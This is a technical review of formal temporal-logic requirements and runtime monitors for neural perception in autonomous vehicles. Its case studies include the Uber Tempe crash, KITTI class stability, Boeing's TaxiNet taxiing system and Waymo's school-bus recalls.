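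The first half of the formula is stricter than the original requirement, because "always, for some object b" holds only if the object is present in every frame until the recording ends. A car that is classified on time and then drives out of view therefore violates the formula, although the original requirement allows objects to disappear. Writing "for every object b: if b = a, then class(b) ≠ none" fixes this, because the condition is automatically true in frames where the object is absent. The second half already has this form.

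### Applying the formula to Tempe

When the formula fails on Uber's records depends on the identifiers. If the woman had one identifier throughout, it fails 5.2 seconds before impact, when her class changed from "vehicle" to "other". But the software treated the object that the lidar detected at that moment as new. If it also gave the object a new identifier, and "other" counts as having no class, then the object met the deadline exactly, because it was classified as "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact. In that case, the formula fails at about 3.8 seconds, when the class began to alternate.

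The car was then about 72 metres from the point of impact. Under the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, stopping would have taken about 42 metres. The car could therefore have stopped in time, but only if the software had treated an unstable class as a reason to brake. Uber's engineers had added the 1-second delay to avoid unnecessary hard braking, and a rule that brakes for every change of class could cause a lot of it. The software could instead have slowed the car gently while an object near the road had no stable class.

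### Six frames of a cyclist

The KITTI example of a cyclist who becomes a pedestrian can illustrate a more detailed rule. The classes come from SqueezeDet, an object detector that Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran on KITTI's images, not from KITTI's own labels. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart. The table shows the object with identifier 2 and the width of its box, calculated from the published coordinates.

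| Frame | Class | Confidence | Box width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 211 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 206 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 213 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 212 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 107 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 189 |

Suppose an object classified as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7 must keep that class, with a confidence above 0.6, for the next 5 frames. Only frame 0, with a confidence of 0.75, meets the precondition, so the requirement applies to frames 1 to 5. Frame 1 has the right class, but its confidence of 0.57 is too low. Frames 2 and 4 have the wrong class, and frame 3 has a confidence of only 0.59. Only frame 5 meets the requirement.

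The rule is violated in frame 1, one frame before the class changes, so a confidence threshold can reveal a problem earlier than a check on the class alone. But the threshold in the precondition can also hide the problem. If the confidence in frame 0 had been 0.69, the precondition would never have been true, and the stream would have satisfied the rule vacuously despite every change of class.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues have a similar rule for pedestrians. If a pedestrian's confidence is above 0.8, it must stay above 0.7 for the next second, with no other box overlapping the pedestrian's. The six frames satisfy this rule only because no pedestrian has a confidence above 0.8. The one in frame 4 has exactly 0.80.

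### What a change of class reveals

An object's true class rarely changes while a car drives past it. Successive frames differ in the object's exact position, the light, the blur and the camera noise, most of which should not affect the predicted class. If the predicted class changes, that reveals an error without any labels, as it does when the prediction differs between two versions of a picture. One wrong frame can cause at most two changes, so k changes in an object's predicted class imply at least k/2 wrong frames. The four changes in the table imply at least two wrong frames, provided that all six boxes belong to the same object.

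A formula about a single trace can express class stability, because it only has to compare pictures from the same recording. It can't express invariance to shadows, which also covers changes that the recording doesn't contain. If a cyclist rides under a tree, the recording shows him with and without the tree's shadow. But a truck doesn't change colour on the road, so a detector that never recognises white trucks can satisfy the formula on every drive. Several things also change between frames, so when the class changes, the formula can't be used to identify which of them caused it.

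The minimum number of wrong frames can also be far below the actual number. Uber's software misclassified the woman at every point in the timeline. If it had called her a vehicle from the first detection to the impact, it would have satisfied the class-stability formula despite being wrong in every frame.

A worse system can even satisfy the formula when a better one violates it. As a car approaches an object, its sensors get more information, and a good classifier may correct "vehicle" to "pedestrian". This violates the formula, because the 1-second allowance covers only objects that have no class yet. A supplier could satisfy the formula by having the software keep the first class it assigns, even if it is wrong. One way to avoid this is to let the software output "unknown" until it has enough evidence, and to test separately, using labelled data, whether the class it then assigns is right.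 A change of class can also be correct at close range, as when a cyclist gets off and starts pushing the bicycle.

Class stability is therefore useful for finding faults but poor for certifying that there are none. It can also be used to compare detectors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Mallick and others to use TQTL to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather. Engineers can run both detectors on the same unlabelled recording and inspect the frames where the results differ.

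### When the tracker is wrong

The formula depends on a tracker, the software that decides which boxes in successive frames belong to the same object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that every object has a unique, correct identifier, but note that some identifiers in their KITTI example are wrong. The published coordinates show how these errors affect the result.

In frames 0, 3 and 5, SqueezeDet draws two boxes on the rider. The "cyclist" box is around 200 pixels wide and apparently includes the bicycle, while the "pedestrian" box is about half as wide. In frame 4 it draws only the narrow box, which is in almost the same place as in frame 3, but its identifier has changed from 3 to 2. The last switch to "pedestrian" in the table therefore looks like an identifier error, in which the detector missed the cyclist and the pedestrian box was given the cyclist's identifier. In frame 2, however,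 the "pedestrian" box is as wide as the cyclist's and in about the same place, so that change of class appears genuine.

Wrong identifiers can hide errors as well as create them. The left edge of object 3 is at pixel 522 in frame 0 and at pixel 877 in frame 1. No pedestrian crosses a third of the picture in 0.04 seconds, so these are evidently two different people. Both have the class "pedestrian", so the class-stability formula is satisfied. A requirement that the boxes overlap would be violated, because these two don't. In the same two frames, the cyclist's boxes overlap over about 91% of the second box's area. Engineers can therefore use STPL's overlap requirement to check the tracker before they trust a result about classes.

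Where identifiers are unreliable, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects whose boxes overlap and whose classes agree. This can't work for class stability, because a formula that compares only objects of the same class can never detect a change of class, so every recording satisfies it. Matching on overlap alone avoids this problem but creates false alarms, since the rider's pedestrian box overlaps the cyclist box. Matching each box to the one that overlaps it most would help in this example, but crowds would still cause mistakes.

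The Tempe crash shows the same dependence on tracking. If a system assigns a new identifier whenever an object's class changes, no identifier ever has more than one class, so the formula is true however often the system reclassifies a pedestrian. An engineer who tests for class stability should therefore also test that identifiers persist, using labels or at least the overlap of bounding boxes.

### Errors in the labels, and the cost of checking

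A requirement can also expose errors in a dataset's labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a requirement that if a high-confidence object away from the edge of the picture is missing from the next frame, another object must be hiding it. They used it to check KITTI's "largely occluded" labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 recordings in its tracking benchmark. In one recording of 390 frames, the formula picked out three in less than 2 seconds. In each, a car labeled "partly occluded" one frame earlier was labeled "largely occluded", which was inconsistent with the labels on other hidden cars.

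These errors concern how much of a car is hidden, not whether it is a car. They matter to anyone who uses the labels as ground truth, for instance to exclude largely hidden objects from a test. A formula of this kind can detect contradictory labels, but a person has to decide which label is wrong.

Checking an STPL formula on a recording can take a lot of computation. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore identify a fragment of the logic whose formulas can be checked in time polynomial in the length of the recording. In this fragment, a formula may store several times, but once it stores a new one, it may no longer use the earlier time or the objects attached to it. The class-stability formula stores one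 time and belongs to the fragment.

Even there, checking time can grow quickly with the number of objects. Checking a formula that refers to three objects at once may require trying every combination of three, so doubling the objects per frame can multiply the work by eight. For the formula about disappearing objects, checking 25 frames took 0.06 seconds with up to 5 objects per frame, 2.4 seconds with up to 20, and 20 seconds with up to 40. Longer recordings also take longer to check. A formula about objects moving to the right took 0.13 seconds for 25 frames and 11.3 seconds for 200, roughly 86 times as long for eight times as many frames.

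Those times are acceptable for testing recordings overnight but would often be too long on the road, because at 25 frames per second a monitor has only 0.04 seconds for each frame. Checking would also take longest on the busiest streets, where there is the most to check.

### Monitoring while the car drives

A runtime monitor also has to work without future data. When a new object appears, a formula with "eventually within 1 second" has no verdict until the object is classified or the second has passed. A formula with "always" and no time limit can fail during the drive, but it can't be confirmed until the drive ends.

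Past-time operators avoid this by referring to frames that the monitor has already seen. "Previous" refers to the last frame, and "since" says that something has held from some earlier moment until now. In this form, class stability becomes

*for every object a in the current frame: if a had a class in the previous frame, it has the same class now.*

The monitor needs to store only one frame and gives a verdict immediately. The deadline changes in a similar way, so that any object that has been in view for 1 second must have a class. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) bases its language for systems with neural networks on a past-time logic of this kind. The logic is first-order, so its formulas can use quantifiers, as TQTL formulas can.

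Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) presented *PerceMon*, a runtime monitor for TQTL and its extensions with spatial operators. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and to ROS, software that passes messages between the parts of a robot, and used it to monitor the output of object detectors and trackers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider such monitoring practical when a requirement covers only a short period. The theoretical complexity is the same as for checking recordings, but a short period gives the monitor far fewer frames to compare.

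A monitor running while the car drives can warn that a classification is unstable, but not that it is consistently wrong. In Tempe, a warning would have helped only if the operator or the software's planner could act on it. The operator was looking down, and the planner had no instruction to slow down for an object whose class kept changing.

### Distances instead of named objects

Every formula so far needs a detector that assigns classes and a tracker that assigns identifiers. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, regard such components as a source of errors and want to avoid building a new one for each new concept in a requirement. Their Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) instead compares camera pictures by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by an already trained encoder. Pictures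 of similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together.

To express "the robot is near the obstacle", an engineer supplies one or more reference pictures of that situation. The statement counts as true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. The engineer can combine such statements with "not", "and", "until" and the usual temporal operators, for example to require that a robot holding an object does not drop it before reaching a deposit box.

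In one example, the reference pictures show a robot's gripper not holding an object, and the formula requires that the gripper never hold it. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The first three frames satisfy the condition. The fourth exceeds the threshold by about 0.02 and violates the formula, and the gripper has in fact grasped the object in that frame.

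Much of what depended on the classifier now depends on the threshold. If the threshold is too small in "whenever the robot is near the obstacle, it must slow down", the monitor may never detect that the robot is near, and the requirement holds vacuously. Kapoor and colleagues set thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of examples to give a statistical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that later pictures come from the same distribution as those examples, so it doesn't cover frost on the lens if none of the examples had any. Kapoor and colleagues report strong agreement between the monitors and the true states in tests with robots that handle objects.

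An ETL formula can't directly replace the class-stability requirement, because an embedding of a whole image has no identifiers for individual objects. The formula can express that the scene resembles one with a pedestrian in it, but not that the object on the left is the same one that was there a second ago, which matters when there are several people on the street.

ETL doesn't remove the problem of invariance either, since a shadow can also move an embedding. Kapoor and colleagues warn that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a requirement depends on. But distances make the problem easier to measure. If a shadow moves an embedding by a distance r, the embedding's distance to the nearest reference can change by at most r. In the gripper example, the first frame is 0.082 below the threshold, so a shadow that moves the embedding by less than that can't push the frame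 over it. The third frame is only 0.006 below the threshold, so a very faint shadow might be enough. An engineer can measure r without labels by encoding the same scene with and without the shadow.

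## TaxiNet, an aircraft that steers by camera

A shadow that changes a network's output may or may not send the vehicle off course. Researchers have examined effects on both the network's output and the aircraft's course in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network takes each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The system is a closed loop because the network's output affects what the camera records next.

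Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave the testers at Berkeley the network without describing its training images, so they didn't know in advance where its gaps might be. After their first experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers are for this copy, but the results with Boeing's network were qualitatively the same.

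### Within 1.5 metres of the line

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a temporal logic with time limits. If d is the aircraft's distance from the line in metres, the formula is

*always( d ≤ 1.5 ).*

The formula has no precondition, and it concerns the whole system. It doesn't mention pictures, shadows or the network.

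Fremont and colleagues also wanted to start the aircraft up to 8 m from the line, which would violate this formula immediately. For those tests they used a weaker form:

*eventually within 10 s, always( d ≤ 1.5 ).*

The aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. This is equivalent to requiring d ≤ 1.5 from the tenth second onwards, so the aircraft's earlier position doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. For example, an aircraft can start on the centerline and swing 5 m away, and still satisfy the formula if it is back within 1.5 m by the tenth second and stays there.

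The published formulas use the cross-track error without taking its absolute value. If distances to the left are negative, the formulas as written set no limit on how far left the aircraft can drift, though the text makes clear that the limit applies on both sides.

### How the formula margin guides a search

A verdict of true or false gives little guidance on where to look for failures. Suppose the aircraft strays at most 0.2 m from the line in one run and 1.4 m in another. Both runs satisfy the first formula, but the second almost violates it, so similar conditions are a good place to search. The formula margin captures this difference. For the first formula, it is

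*margin = 1.5 − the greatest distance from the line during the run.*

The two runs have margins of 1.3 and 0.1, and a run that reaches 4 m has a margin of −2.5. A run with a positive margin satisfies the formula, and one with a negative margin violates it. The weaker form uses the same calculation but leaves out the first 10 seconds. In general, "always" takes the smallest margin over the relevant period and "eventually" takes the largest.

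Falsification is an automated search for situations that violate a requirement. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs a simulation, computes the margin and can use the result to choose the next conditions. They described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for defining scenes and their probabilities. Earlier Scenic programs had fixed probabilities, so the team added parameters that VerifAI can adjust between runs. One of VerifAI's methods, cross-entropy sampling, gradually makes the conditions that led to low margins more likely.

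### Nearly half the runs failed

Random sampling found plenty of failures in the first experiment, so a guided search was unnecessary. Each run had a random time between 6 am and 6 pm and one of six cloud types, and a third of runs had rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

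In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway entirely in 9.1% of the runs. The runs gave the researchers many failures to examine, but these figures don't predict how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary taxiing, where an aircraft would seldom start 8 m from the line.

To find out which part of the system caused the failures, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failed cases. Every run then satisfied the weaker requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. A different controller might have tolerated some of those errors, so improving the controller is still an option.

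Plots of the margin against each condition showed that TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. Where another runway crossed the test runway, about 1,450 m along, the margin fell to around −30, so the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the line. The centreline and edge markings are obscured at the crossing. An invariance requirement wouldn't address that failure, because the network needs those markings to estimate its position.

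### The aircraft's own shadow

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Pictures taken under a clear afternoon sky are bright and sharp, but brightness alone could not be the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

After comparing pictures from different times, Fremont and colleagues suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was another cause of the network's errors. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across the view during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter.

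They tested this with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, changing only the time of day, and ran the simulations with and without X-Plane's shadows. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon when shadows were on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. Time of day changes both brightness and shadows, so only the runs without shadows could separate the two effects.

This test checks the invariance of the whole system. The two simulations start from the same place, and their first pictures differ only in the shadows. Once the steering differs, the aircraft move to different places, so their pictures differ in other ways too. The test therefore shows that shadows affect where the aircraft goes, but it doesn't measure how much a shadow changes a single estimate. That would require pairs of pictures taken from the same position.

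Fremont and colleagues originally varied the position and appearance of another irrelevant feature, a tyre mark on the runway. They removed it from the tests because its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. Either the network was largely invariant to the mark, or the controller tolerated the changes it caused in the network's output.

### What retraining achieved

Fremont and colleagues trained new networks on X-Plane pictures, using as many pictures as for the original network.

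| Training pictures | Met the weaker requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread samples of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More pictures of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per network, chance could easily explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the one between 3.9% and 0.6%. Retraining also made performance consistent throughout the day under every cloud type. This suggests the shadow no longer matters much. Repeating the test with shadows switched off would check this directly.

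The extra pictures of the crossing improved steering there, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line. The network trained with them did worse than the other two new ones over the rest of the runway. Adding failures to the training set didn't always help. When Fremont and colleagues continued training the 82% network with 20% more pictures, all from the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. It rose to 85% when they added the same number of random pictures instead.

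The researchers consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. Even the improvement is hard to generalise, because training and testing used the same simulator. The training pictures for the 82% and 83% networks also came from the same Scenic program as the tests, so these networks were trained on the same mix of conditions they were tested on. The results show that a network can learn to cope with the shadows X-Plane draws, but a real wing's shadow on wet concrete may look different. X-Plane also seemed to draw rain only at settings of about 25% or more, so the tests left out light rain.

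### How large an error the controller tolerates

The MTL formula constrains the aircraft's position, and the failed invariance explains why the aircraft went wrong on clear afternoons. Neither requirement implies the other. A network that gives the same estimate for every picture is invariant but can't steer the aircraft back to the line, and a network that depends on shadows may still keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line if the controller tolerates the errors.

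A simplified version of TaxiNet, which researchers use to test verification methods, makes the tolerance easy to calculate. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give its steering law as

*steering angle = −0.74 × estimated cross-track error − 0.44 × estimated heading error.*

Suppose a shadow shifts every position estimate 1 m to the right, but the heading estimates are correct. The aircraft settles where the estimated cross-track error is zero, which is 1 m to the left of the line. It satisfies the 1.5 m requirement, although the network is not invariant to the shadow. With a shift of 1.6 m, the aircraft would violate the requirement.

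The benchmark's aircraft moves at 5 m/s and changes its steering angle once a second. If the error alternates every second between 2 m to the left and 2 m to the right, the aircraft turns slightly one way and then back, and strays only a few centimetres from the line, assuming the angles are in degrees. The alternating 2 m error would score worse than the steady 1.6 m error in a test on single pictures, but only the steady error violates the requirement. A tolerance for single pictures must therefore assume the worst case, a persistent error, unless the requirement also limits how errors change over time.

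### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

Engineers can also estimate how often the network's errors will lead to a failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this by replacing the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, and then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures from Boeing. A confusion matrix counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true value. For headings, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the line, it is:

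| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

When the aircraft is heading straight, the network estimates its heading correctly with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675 and estimates "left" with probability 0.304.

Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. A program called PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The 8 m limit is much looser than the 1.5 m requirement.

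The first two steps are short enough to work out by hand. An aircraft on the line and heading straight gets a position estimate of "centre" with probability 0.842 and "left" with probability 0.010. The controller turns it right if the estimates are "centre" and "heading left", or if the position estimate is "left" and the heading estimate is "straight" or "left":

*0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.*

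This unnecessary turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. In the model, a second right turn takes it past 35 degrees. For that to happen, the network usually has to mistake the position for the centre (0.339) and the right heading for a left one (211 / 1,972 = 0.107). Adding the rare case in which it places the aircraft to the left of the line gives

*0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.*

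The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Turning left first adds almost nothing to the total, because the network never classified a left heading as a right one. PRISM does the same calculation for every possible path over many steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' position counts include eight cases in which the network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, although they write that it makes no "blatant" errors of this kind. The network also mistook 211 right headings for left ones. These errors matter more because they can make the controller turn the aircraft further in the wrong direction.

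### Bright and dark pictures

The Markov chain treats each picture as a new random draw, but poor light or a shadow lasts for many pictures, and the errors it causes may last as well. As with the steering law, a persistent error can be much more dangerous than one that keeps changing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with separate confusion matrices for bright and dark pictures. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright pictures and 53.87% on the dark ones.

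The errors in the dark were also skewed in one direction. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network estimated "centred, heading left" 621 times and gave the correct answer only 499 times. In the model, that error makes the controller turn right.

Watson and colleagues then calculated the highest probability of an error within 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

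| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright for 40 steps | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark for 40 steps | 0.551 |
| Random at each step | 0.307 |

The last row uses one confusion matrix for all the pictures, as the earlier study did. Its result of 0.307 is ten times the risk in bright light and just over half the risk in the dark, so it describes neither condition well.

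Watson and colleagues say that readers should take the probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are highly simplified. The models still treat errors within each lighting condition as independent from one picture to the next. Comparing two sets of different pictures also doesn't isolate the cause the way switching off the shadows did.

### Rejecting doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard that rejects pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard uses rules about the activity of neurons in the network's later layers. They learned these rules from 5,554 other pictures by looking for activity that went with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If a picture matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. In their model, the aircraft stops after ten rejections in a row.

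The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 pictures, or 82.1%. Heading accuracy was 76% on the accepted pictures, compared with 69.99% on the full set, and position accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78%. The calculated probability of an error also fell. However, the network had put the heading in the right range for 840 of the 1,983 pictures the guard rejected.

Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system would very rarely have to stop, and took this as a sign that the mechanism works well. However, their result assumes that each picture passes or fails the check independently of the others. If 17.9% of pictures fail, the probability of ten failures in a row is then 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. But a shadow that causes one rejection will probably still be there in the next picture. Rejections on a real taxiway would therefore tend to come in long runs, and the aircraft could stop far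 more often than the model predicts. Other researchers have tried a different approach in fog, correcting pictures while the system runs instead of rejecting them.

### Deriving what the controller needs

Engineers can start from the controller and work out which perception errors it can tolerate, instead of measuring the errors the network makes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues do this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), using a model with three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. They first check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. They then allow the network to output anything and trace every path that ends with the aircraft leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Working backwards, they forbid any estimate after which no later output can prevent failure. The remaining sequences of estimates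 form the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. Three of the nine possible pairs of estimates are then acceptable:

- right of the line, heading right (the correct answer)
- right of the line, heading straight
- centred, heading right.

All three pairs make the controller turn left, so the two wrong ones are harmless. If the aircraft is centred and heading straight, any single pair is acceptable, because one unnecessary turn doesn't cause an error in this model.

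Accuracy can therefore greatly understate how often the network does what the controller needs. For an aircraft to the right of the line and heading right, the paper's probabilities for TaxiNet give 0.602 for a correct position and 0.516 for a correct heading. Treating the two as independent, as the paper's model does, the probability that both are correct is 0.602 × 0.516 = 0.31. The probability that the pair is acceptable is

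*0.602 × (0.516 + 0.377) + 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.74.*

Here 0.377 is the probability of estimating a straight heading, and 0.398 is the probability of estimating a central position. The network is fully correct 31% of the time but gives the controller an acceptable answer 74% of the time.

A simple perception contract is a rule that specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state. If the network always satisfies the contract, the controller keeps the aircraft safe. The contract also sets a reasonable limit on invariance, since a shadow may change the estimate as long as the new estimate is acceptable. Boeing uses the rules from this study to help decide what to require of the network.

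But Watson and colleagues point out that a contract gives no measure of risk if the network breaks it, and in this example TaxiNet breaks it 26% of the time. Hsieh and others (2022) use data to look for a contract that keeps the system safe and fits the network's actual behaviour. Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that this gives a statistical measure of how closely the network follows the contract, but no strong guarantee for the whole system.

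### A monitor that doesn't need the true position

Păsăreanu and colleagues generate a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, because the true position isn't available during operation. They use it as a runtime monitor that stops the system before an unsafe estimate takes effect. The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the monitor has only 7. With 101 position ranges instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and takes 81.5 seconds to generate.

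The monitor is this small because the modelled aircraft always moves exactly as the controller commands. Its starting position is known and the estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can work out its true position from the sequence of estimates. The aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading in the model, which matches the monitor's seven states. A real aircraft also responds to wind, slopes and uneven brakes, so its true position would gradually drift from the one the monitor calculates, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

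Even in the model, the monitor often stops the aircraft. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, both for TaxiNet and for a network with a different accuracy, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate network. Better perception therefore lets the aircraft taxi for longer before it has to stop, although the monitor keeps both versions safe.

### Replacing the camera with a model

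Confusion matrices and contracts leave out the pictures themselves. Another approach is to train a generative model to produce the picture the camera would take from a given position. A verifier can then analyse the generative model, the network and the controller together. According to Akinwande and colleagues, Katz and others did this for TaxiNet in 2022. They reduced the pictures to 128 numbers (8 × 16 grey pixels), compared with 216,000 for TaxiNet's 360 × 200 colour pictures. They also divided the possible starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. Cai and others verified the same simplified system in 2025.

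The combined network is still used as a test problem. In one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that vary the picture, and verifiers must check that the output stays close to that of a simpler linear model. A proof of this shows that the linear model is a good approximation, but not that the aircraft stays on the runway.

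The two numbers that vary the picture in Katz's model have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which shadows or weather a proof over a range of them covers. Akinwande and colleagues trained a different generative model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. A proof over a range of lighting conditions would then mean that the aircraft stays on the runway in any light within that range, even if the network's estimates change. It would also cover errors that persist for the whole run, which the confusion-matrix models treat as a series of separate chance errors.

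For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only how realistic their model's pictures were. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the model scored 0.904 on simulated pictures it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.849 for a model of almost the same size from the 2022 study. They tried their proof method on a car that must brake for an obstacle, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generative model, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464. The earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided.

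These proofs apply to the generated pictures. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models only on simulated frames, and nothing formally connects the models to a real camera.

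## School buses and road rules written over scene graphs

Boeing set TaxiNet's 1.5 m limit itself, but a car on a public road must also meet requirements set by traffic law. Some of these already have an explicit precondition. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, on the driver's side. All 50 states then require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

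Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly broken this rule. The official documents contain no statement that the taxis failed to detect the buses.

### Why the cars drove on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an evaluation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) does not give a cause. NHTSA considers other such incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

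On 10 December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It said that the cars were stopped or stopping for a bus when the software determined that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle, so they moved off to get out of the way. The rule against impeding priority vehicles already existed, but the problem began with a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

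NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather. A driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

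| Document | Cause it gives |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's evaluation, October 2025 | none |
| Waymo's recall report, December 2025 | prediction and planning |
| NTSB's preliminary report on the January incident | none yet, but it records a wrong answer from remote assistance |
| NHTSA's recall query, November 2026 | still to be determined |

None of the four gives perception as the cause. The software may have asked the assistant because it was unsure about the signals, or Waymo may have programmed its cars to ask routinely. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's own report doesn't make that connection.

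The number of incidents is uncertain. Topka (2025) emailed Waymo for NHTSA in November 2025 that the Austin school district had documented 19 (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025, while The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives six. If any of Atlanta's cases happened before 20 August, the software release can't have caused them.

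Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Either the correction was inadequate or these incidents had other causes.

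Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because someone has to notice and report a violation before a citation is issued. Waymo received no citation for the first event it linked to the defect, and the period since March includes the summer holidays. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident.

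### The rule as a formula

A scene graph suits this rule because it describes a scene as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The objects are the car, the bus and the road. The attributes are each vehicle's speed, whether the bus's red lights are flashing and whether its stop arm is extended. The relations are that the bus is ahead of the car and that both are on the same road.

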